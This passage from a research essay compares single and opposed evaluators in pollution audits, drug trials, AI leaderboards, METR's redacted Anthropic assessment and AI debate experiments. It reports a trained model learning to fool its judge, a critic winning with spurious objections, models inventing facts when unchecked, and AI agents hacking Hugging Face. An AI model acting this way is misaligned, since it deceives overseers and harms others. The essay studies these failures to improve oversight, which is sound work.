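In the new arrangement, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians repeated some of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The same reduction would cut the 52 false reports in the example to about 10. A report of compliance would then lower the regulator's probability of a violation to 20%, and her expected loss would be 0.083.

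Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system gave ordinary auditors a reason to lie, and did not just attract dishonest ones.

Random assignment and a common payment pool remove different pressures on auditors. If plants can choose, they need to find only one lenient auditor, and strict auditors lose customers. Random assignment prevents this, but a plant that still paid its auditor directly could delay or withhold payment after a bad report, a threat the pool removes. Neither change gives the auditor a reason to measure carefully, since he earns the same fee for guessing. He also lacks the wish to persuade that drives search in Xu and Suen's model, so he needs another motive, which the repeat readings and the accuracy pay could supply.

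The experiment introduced these changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment and pooled pay would achieve without the checks. A regulator who copied only the cheaper parts might achieve much less.

An opposed auditor would have been a weaker remedy. Suppose residents near a plant hired an auditor who wanted to report high emissions. If he could also invent readings, the regulator would often see one reading just below the limit and another far above it, with no way to choose between them, much like the receivers in Trento whose two senders contradicted each other. The technicians who repeated the readings in Gujarat were also second evaluators, but they were neutral. A compulsory register would have done little, because the auditors were already filing reports and the reports were false.

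The new arrangement also led plants to cut their emissions, by about 0.21 of a standard deviation on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about violations. The disclosure models have no such effect, because the drug either works or doesn't and no evaluator can change that. When the people being audited can change their behaviour, an accurate audit can have value beyond informing the regulator. However, each plant had one main auditor under either arrangement, so the results do not show whether two auditors with opposite interests would have deterred pollution better or worse than one.

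### Drug trials that never appear

Trials paid for by a drug's manufacturer tend to favour the drug, but this alone does not show that the money affects the results, because a company may fund trials of drugs that are better or test them against weak alternatives. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) found that companies do both. To separate these choices from the effect of sponsorship, Oostrom compared trials with different sponsors that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs, or the same drug against a placebo.

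The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded alone, but in only one of the three with other funding. All of these trials were randomized, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug.

Another example is paroxetine, an antidepressant that several trials compared with a placebo. The figures are the average shares of patients whose depression scores fell by at least half:

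| Trials | Patients on paroxetine | Patients on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored by the drug's maker | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Not sponsored by the drug's maker | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, sponsorship raised a drug's reported advantage by 0.17 of a standard deviation, about half the average advantage of 0.35. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant benefit, from a base of 24%, and 28 points more likely to rank as the best drug in the trial, from a base of 39%.

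Unlike the forensic experts and the auditors, the trials were not randomly assigned sponsors. Companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, when results might be better by chance, but controlling for time since approval only reduced the effect to 0.14.

Oostrom then asked whether sponsors ran their trials differently or published them differently. Sponsored and other trials of the same drugs were similar in length, dose, number of patients and severity of illness. The remaining differences in these features explained only about 4% of the effect, although the estimate is imprecise and the true share could be as high as 45%. Trials may also have differed in ways the data do not record, such as how closely doctors monitored patients.

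Publication explained much more. Sponsors were more likely to publish a trial if their own drug had done well, and this link was weaker for drugs without a sponsor in the trial. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, which earlier researchers had found through registries, regulators, companies and freedom-of-information requests. To estimate how many others were missing, Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Results from only 23% of them were in the data, or roughly one trial in four. How much of the sponsorship effect disappears depends on how one fills this gap:

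| Assumption about the missing trials | Reduction in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| There are none beyond the 77 | 20% |
| Each of the 77 stands for four similar trials | About 50% |
| Every trial in the data, published or not, stands for four, and the missing ones resemble the 77 | About 90% |

The last estimate counts each unpublished trial 19 times, so a few unusual trials could change it greatly. The missing trials may also differ from the ones researchers found. Unpublished results probably account for a large part of the effect, but the data are not enough to tell whether that part is closer to half or to nearly all of it.

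Readers of these trials can usually find out who paid for them and can guess which drug the sponsor favours, but they don't know how many other trials the sponsor ran. The same missing information made the best of several private tests hard to interpret in the earlier models. Readers could discount every sponsored result by the average effect. Oostrom roughly estimates that appropriate discounting would be associated with 10% fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs and 8–18% fewer prescriptions. But an average discount is too harsh on a company that published everything and too lenient on one that hid three trials out of four.

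A compulsory register addresses this because it lets readers count what is missing. In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began to require that researchers register a trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it there. The sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after that date. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, although that difference is significant only at the 10% level. Registration may not explain the whole decline, because attitudes to publication were changing over the same years and a US law of 2007 required companies to report the results of many trials. However, Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of the trials complied with the law, and by 2020 the authorities had not fined anyone.

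Random assignment and pooled pay would help less here than in Gujarat if the company still owned the results. The company could accept whichever laboratory it was assigned and then not publish trials with unfavorable results. To prevent this, the laboratory or whoever managed the pool would need the right to publish.

Rival companies already act as opposed evaluators in this market. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was 83% of the average advantage when comparing industry-funded trials only with one another, and 39% when comparing them with trials that had no sponsor. Oostrom attributes the larger effect to the companies' opposite interests. A doctor who reads trials from both companies therefore sees two slanted accounts. Their biases may offset each other, but neither company can publish trials the other has hidden.

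The study takes the trials as given, so it does not show whether a company runs fewer of them when a rival is testing the same drugs, as Xu and Suen's model predicts. It also does not show whether compulsory registration discourages trials, the danger Henry identified. Answering either question would require knowing how many trials companies would have run under other conditions.

### Developers who choose among private tests

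The same selection can occur when the evaluators are impartial. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. Users give the same prompt to two unnamed models and pick the answer they prefer, and these votes determine each model's score. The voters are people, not the AI judges now common in other tests, and they do not know whose models they are comparing.

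*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of direct comparisons. They also submitted several versions of their own to the real leaderboard and found that a developer could gain from this even when the versions were identical.

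Part of the gain from choosing the best version is luck. If each version received 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance would move its score by a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of ten identical versions would score about 10 points too high and the best of 27 about 13. A gain of 100 points must therefore come mostly from real differences in how much users like the versions. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove the part of the gain due to luck, but not the part due to these differences.

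Even a real difference in scores can mislead, because a developer with 27 attempts can learn what the leaderboard's users like, perhaps a certain length or tone, and choose the version that suits them best. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns about models fitted too closely to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard. The winning version may be no better at anything else, and a developer who had only one attempt will look worse by comparison. In April 2025, Meta promoted the leaderboard score of a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, but it released a different version for people to download.

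The leaderboard's operators rejected much of the criticism. They argued that a developer was not treated unfairly just because another submitted more models. They also said that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense, because nobody else could test them. The first argument is strong only if all developers knew about private testing and had similar access to it, which Singh and colleagues dispute. The second is a reason not to list private versions beside the public models, but the operators could still publish how many versions a developer tested to get each score.

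Such a count would be a simple register. Readers already know that every developer wants a high score, so they mainly lack the number of attempts. Limiting attempts and banning the withdrawal of scores would also help. Independent assignment would add little, because the leaderboard already sets the matchups between models and developers cannot choose the voters.

Competition between developers does not reveal the missing scores either. Unlike Milgrom and Roberts's rivals, each developer holds only its own scores, and a competitor's success gives it a reason to test more versions. A critic with access to the leaderboard's private records could publish the missing scores, but so could anyone else with that access, whether or not they opposed the developer. Singh and colleagues studied how developers use a single leaderboard, and did not test whether a second one, with different users or stricter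 rules, would help buyers choose a model.

### Evidence that the assessed company can redact

In the examples so far, sponsors affected an evaluator's judgement or readings, or the choice of results to publish. A company can also let an outsider reach an independent conclusion and then prevent the outsider from showing the evidence.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The staff thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

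METR had seen internal test scores, data on computing power and employee surveys, and had interviewed about 15 people. But the agreement let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as saying that it submitted about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them.

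Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help its competitors. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, gave a parliamentary committee the same reason for the redactions.

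Readers of METR's report know that the hidden evidence exists, which removes one obstacle to unraveling. But they still cannot assume it is bad for Anthropic, because publishing it would have drawbacks whatever it showed.

Anthropic's preferred verdict is also unclear. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress might attract investors but alarm regulators or the public. Readers therefore can't tell which way to adjust their beliefs for the missing pages. One indication of the direction comes from METR's separate review of a risk report Anthropic had published in August. METR read both the public version and a private one, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

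Readers could see the conclusion, but the redactions hid the grounds for it, so they had to rely on METR's judgement. That is a serious limitation because, as METR acknowledged, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and METR's own staff disagreed about what it meant.

Opposed evaluators could help here even without bringing new evidence. Suppose Anthropic gave the same access to one critic who expected METR to understate the acceleration and another who expected METR to exaggerate it. If both read the hidden pages and agreed with METR, outsiders would have more reason to believe the estimate without seeing the pages. If they disagreed, outsiders would learn that the evidence was open to dispute but could not settle the dispute. In both cases Anthropic could still redact what the critics wrote, so adding them would provide a check on METR's judgement but would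 not limit Anthropic's secrecy.

Pooled funding would not solve the problem, because METR already takes no payment for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But AI companies give it free access to their models, and it needs their permission to examine internal data. An evaluator that doesn't need a company's money may still depend on that company for future access.

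This pressure can affect a report even when the company does not ask for changes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which AI agents powered by OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face. The investigators stood by their findings, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

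Random assignment of evaluators would weaken this pressure, since a company could no longer pick one it expected to be lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their evaluators and negotiate over what those evaluators may publish. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026. Anthropic said that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

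Random assignment would also require companies to admit whichever evaluator they were assigned. That probably requires a law, because a company that can refuse evaluators can still choose among them. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed a regulator with legal powers to demand independent verification of developers' safety claims, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

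A compulsory register would make it harder for a company to hide that it had carried out an internal study. METR's report partly does this already, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But knowing that a study exists does not reveal what it found, and Anthropic objects to publishing the findings.

Confidential disclosure to a body that does not compete with Anthropic would answer much of that objection. On 4 December, White declined to give the committee the full report. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons not to publish the report did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. The committee could then check whether the evidence supported METR's estimate, but the public would have to trust the committee as well.

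METR was the only outside evaluator in this assessment, so nobody can compare its estimate with what an opposed evaluator would have concluded from the same data. The case also doesn't show whether Anthropic would have given as much access to two evaluators, or to one whose report it could not redact.

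## Experiments with AI systems as evaluators

AI models also act as evaluators when they check other models' answers, review documents or advise people who know less than they do. Researchers who study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, have run many experiments in which one or two advisers try to persuade a less informed judge. Unlike the field studies, these experiments directly compare one biased adviser with two opposed ones. The advisers are the evaluators, and the judge, a person or a language model, is the decision maker.

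### One consultant or two debaters

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win. They tested the idea only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits and left debates in ordinary language for later work.

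Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran such debates with people. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story she hadn't read. In a debate, two experts who could read the story argued for opposite answers. In the alternative, called consultancy, a single expert was equally likely to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Experts could write what they liked and show her short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 participants were on New York University's debating team.

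*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question but made language models the experts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive one.

| Experts | Judges | Correct with one consultant | Correct with two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74% | 84% |
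| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 54% | 76% |

Without any advice, the people in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right 60% of the time and the models 48%.

The marked passages resemble the evidence in the disclosure models because an expert can withhold them but can't forge them. Both debaters have the whole story, like the fully informed rivals in Milgrom and Roberts's model. In that model, an opponent helps a decision maker who can't work out what a lone adviser has left out. The judges' mistakes fit this account, since a judge who has never seen the story can't easily tell which passage is missing. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of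 a dishonest consultant.

But the experts were given the story, and neither had evidence that the other lacked. The experiments therefore do not test the conditions under which Xu and Suen found that a second evaluator can do harm, in which each side has its own evidence and must work to find it.

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The design of consultancy guarantees part of this decline. The consultant argues for the wrong answer in half of the cases, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half of the time.

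### An adviser whose side is random

The judge doesn't know which answer the consultant will defend until the consultant speaks, but the regulator in the running example knows from the start that the drug company wants approval. To see how much this knowledge helps, suppose a coin flip decides whether a lone evaluator wants the drug approved or rejected, and the regulator doesn't know the result. As before, the evaluator has a trial with probability 0.8, the trial is right 90% of the time, and he shows it only if it supports the outcome he wants.

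His silence may now hide a good result or a bad one, so it leaves her belief at 0.5 instead of 0.233. He shows a result 40% of the time, which leaves a loss of 0.09, and otherwise her loss is 0.25. Her expected loss is

$$0.4 \times 0.09 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.186$$

compared with 0.143 when she knows his bias. Not knowing his bias therefore costs her as much as ignoring his silence would.

With two opposed evaluators, the decision-maker doesn't need to be told which one has which bias. Whichever evaluator shows a good result must be the one who wants approval, and if both are silent, her belief is 1/2 regardless of which is which. Her loss with the pair is therefore 0.100 either way. Adding an opponent lowers her loss by 0.043 if she knew the first evaluator's bias and by 0.086 if she didn't, so an experiment that hid the lone evaluator's bias would double the apparent benefit of opposition.

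A consultant hides less than this because it has to argue for an answer, which shows the judge which side it is on. If she also knows that the side was assigned at random, she can count a lack of convincing passages against that answer, just as the regulator counts the company's silence against the drug. In the example, that would bring her loss back to 0.143. She would be wrong to treat the consultant's advocacy itself as evidence that the answer is right.

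The coin-flip example fits many ordinary uses of AI models better than it fits consultancy. Nobody assigns a side to a model that reviews a drug dossier, but training may have taught it to agree with its user or to prefer text that resembles its own. If it reports no problems, the user may not know which problems it tends to overlook.

Telling a model which side to take doesn't guarantee a strong bias. Michael and colleagues found that judges with GPT-4 as their consultant were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 defended false answers so badly that judges could tell they were false. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

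### Advisers that choose their own side

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate did better on all of them than consultancy in which the consultant was assigned a side at random. But the researchers warned that such a consultant is probably easy to beat, because it argues for the wrong answer half of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites another critique of this comparison that also proposes a measure of how strongly each arrangement rewards truth over deception.

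A fairer comparison is with open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it believes. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model chose the right answer 88% of the time when it had an article to consult, 84% on other text questions and 71% on questions with images. A judge who always followed it would therefore be right far more than half of the time.

They compared this with open debate, in which one model defends the answer it believes and the other must argue against it. When only the advisers could see the article, judges were more accurate with the consultant. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well either way, and weaker judges did better with the consultant. So when the adviser could choose its side, judges were often at least as accurate with one adviser as with two.

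But the two arrangements led to different mistakes. Judges found the open consultant about as convincing when wrong as when right. In open debate, they rejected many more of the stronger model's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful because it trains the model to repeat that answer.

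In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) relaxed the rules further. One model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, then says whether it agrees. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is right. They measured success by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions.

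Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. In one of the three pairings that improved, a simpler prompt halved the gain. In all three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

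In a preliminary test on the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried a second consultant instead of a critic, but this did not close the gap. In the disclosure models with free evidence, a like-minded ally was slightly better than a rival, but that ally brought a new trial. The second consultant added more advocacy and did not check the first one's solution. The critic was not really an opponent either, since it could agree with the solution. The result therefore supports an independent check more than it supports opposition.

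### Arguments without checkable evidence

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which advisers can show verified evidence. They point out that if the judge couldn't trust the quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The Trento experiment had this problem, since its opposed senders could contradict each other but had no way to prove their claims.

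Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the advisers could quote from an article that the judge couldn't read, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than they were alone. Letting the judge read the article improved accuracy more than debate did. When the judge and advisers had the same information, debate helped little or not at all compared with no advice, and sometimes made the judge less accurate.

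Two later studies nevertheless found that debate can help on factual questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy for every type of judge. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, about the same as two ordinary language models. Models that took on the personas of human participants did better than both the humans and the ordinary models.

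In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The five experiments included 507 people, each of whom saw only one exchange. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments and had no hidden source to quote from. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. The debate group started 10 points lower, so the groups ended only about 9 points apart, and 57.6% isn't far above a coin flip.

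Debate helped language models less consistently than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Both models already knew most of the answers, so an adviser could teach them less and had more chances to mislead them. The difference between people and models therefore partly reflects how much help each needed.

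People's gains may also be limited to the question debated. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related question instead, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

### Whether a rival changes anyone's effort

No experiment with AI advisers has tested Xu and Suen's prediction that an evaluator searches less when another is also searching. The closest evidence is how much of the story human experts chose to quote in Michael and colleagues' experiment. A lone consultant quoted 402 of the 500 characters allowed per round. Two debaters, who shared the same allowance, quoted 362 between them, or about 181 each. Over a whole session, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story and debaters 3.5%.

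Michael and colleagues suggest that judges distrust a consultant's claims, so he needs more evidence to support them, while a debater's claim gains credibility if his opponent can't refute it. This resembles Xu and Suen's mechanism, in which suspicion makes a lone evaluator work harder and a rival reduces some of that pressure. But the experts already had the story, so their quotations show how much evidence they disclosed, not how hard they looked for it. Judges were also less accurate with the consultant, even though he gave them more evidence. A dishonest consultant can quote many passages and still leave out the one that matters.

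The judge may also make less effort, which the disclosure models don't consider. Elasky and colleagues examined how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges had checked it in at least 78% of these cases, with or without a critic. In one of the other pairings, where the judge was a small version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The judge summarised the critic's objections instead of testing them. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the critic seems mostly to have replaced the judge's own checking.

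In the three successful pairings, the critic was also better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, while in the other two it was about equally good. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it knows more than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims, though five pairings are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions.

#### Training a model against a critic

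A model could learn to respond to a rival if its training rewarded it for doing so. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each answer eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. When the model trained without an opponent, its rewards kept rising but its answers eventually got worse, because it was learning to fool the judge.

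In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that saw the answer and argued to the judge. The critic's reward was the share of verdicts against the answer, so the two sides had opposed interests. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when rewards came from the true answers.

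This result is compatible with Xu and Suen's. Their evaluators can only search for evidence and hide it, while the Gemini model could also earn rewards by making a wrong answer look right. A critic makes deception less likely to earn rewards, which gives the model more reason to solve the problem. The experiment didn't measure how hard the model worked, and the debate version also used different training settings.

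When the critic could write at any length, it learned to win almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues prevented this by limiting it to 150 words, which risked cutting off useful explanations. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which answers improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. So a critic can mislead a judge who has weaknesses to exploit, even when the critic's interest in finding fault is known exactly.

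### How models read omissions

The case for a single biased evaluator requires the decision maker to be suspicious of silence. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies how language models handle missing information in games about job applications, insurance claims and used cars. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts, and may state, misstate or leave out each one. Stating a fact carries a small penalty. The receiver can check some of the sender's claims and then has to guess every fact.

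As senders, the models behaved much as the theory assumes. In one test, Grok 4.1 Fast was the sender and GPT-5 mini the receiver. When the receiver could not check anything, Grok invented and exaggerated freely. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about everything Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped inventing things and revealed only favourable facts.

As receivers, the models were much less suspicious. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far a receiver's guesses about omitted facts fell below average, weighting each fact by its importance. In the games with 12 facts, the five receivers scored between 0.03 and 0.10. In the games with 24 facts, senders left out between half and three quarters of the information, weighted by importance. Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini still scored within 0.02 of zero, which means that on average they guessed as if omissions carried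 no information.

That is how the naive regulator treats silence, and in the example with costly search she did better with two opposed evaluators than with one. Language models that read omissions this way would also do better with two. But the measure may make the models look more naive than they are. A sender might omit a fact to save the cost of stating it, and for some facts the sender gained when the receiver guessed accurately, not when it guessed high, so an ideal receiver wouldn't always assume the worst. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be more sceptical.

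A decision maker who reads a long document must first notice that something is missing. Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *AbsenceBench* that language models do this poorly, but that they do much better when placeholders mark where text is missing.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness in medicine. Models were given a transcript of a consultation and separately scored two versions of the doctor's note, one of which contained an error. They gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Chance would be 50%. The paper cites an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the problem may be specific to machines.

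The model did better when it had to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The best version found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised a false alarm on 6.2% of the complete ones. Rewording the prompt, improving it automatically and voting among several judgments made little difference.

The models in this test had the full transcript, so they could in principle have found every omission. A regulator reading a company's dossier has no such record of what the company knows. A trial register would give her, or a model she uses, a list of expected results to check the dossier against.

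### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

A second evaluator can't correct an error that he shares. Suppose two evaluators each miss a fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the figure is

$$0.04 + 0.16\,r$$

which is 12% for a correlation of 0.5. The second evaluator then catches only 40% of the faults that the first one misses, instead of 80%.

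Shared errors have a similar effect in the running example. Suppose two evaluators always have a trial, show every result and are each right 90% of the time. The regulator's loss is 0.090 with one of them and 0.055 with both if their errors are independent:

| Correlation between errors | Both miss a fault that each misses 20% of the time | Share of the first one's misses that the second catches | Regulator's loss with two open evaluators |
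|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 7% | 64% | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 0.074 |
| 0.77 | 16% | 18% | 0.083 |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0.090 |

In the expert panels, whether an ally or a rival was better depended on how correlated the experts were in having evidence. The correlation here is of a different kind, because both evaluators have evidence but it tends to be wrong in the same cases.

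The table's row for 0.77 is based on *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts lowers the average squared error by only 15% when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53% when it is 0.2. The faults that reviewers miss could be more or less correlated than forecasting errors, so the table only illustrates what such a correlation would imply.

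Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or architecture, and among more accurate models. Replacing both evaluators with more accurate ones may therefore reduce their errors but increase the share they have in common.

The measure avoids counting two models as similar just because both know the right answer. In 2025, Goel and colleagues proposed another measure that also corrects for accuracy but considers agreement on right answers and the probabilities that models give to each option. Kim and colleagues think it may be better when those probabilities are available. Neither measure completely separates shared habits from the difficulty of the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

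When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote.

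Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) used several leading models to judge the quality of debates and found that they often agreed strongly, partly because some belonged to the same family. Accuracy estimates based on their agreement did not reliably match the official scores.

Letting models talk to each other can make this worse. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) explains that as models exchange arguments over several rounds, their answers become more correlated because they are working from increasingly similar material. Good criticism can improve their answers in the first rounds, but later rounds add less and a final vote becomes less useful. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining language models significantly improved their accuracy.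 When similar judges discussed a question, those in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than mistaken ones. With more diverse judges, the pattern reversed.

Assigning opposite sides to two copies of a model changes what they look for, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. The copies can still correct each other to some extent. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems but judged solutions correctly 76–91% of the time. A checker that approved every solution would have been right only about 60–74% of the time, so the models must have recognised some of their own mistakes when checking.
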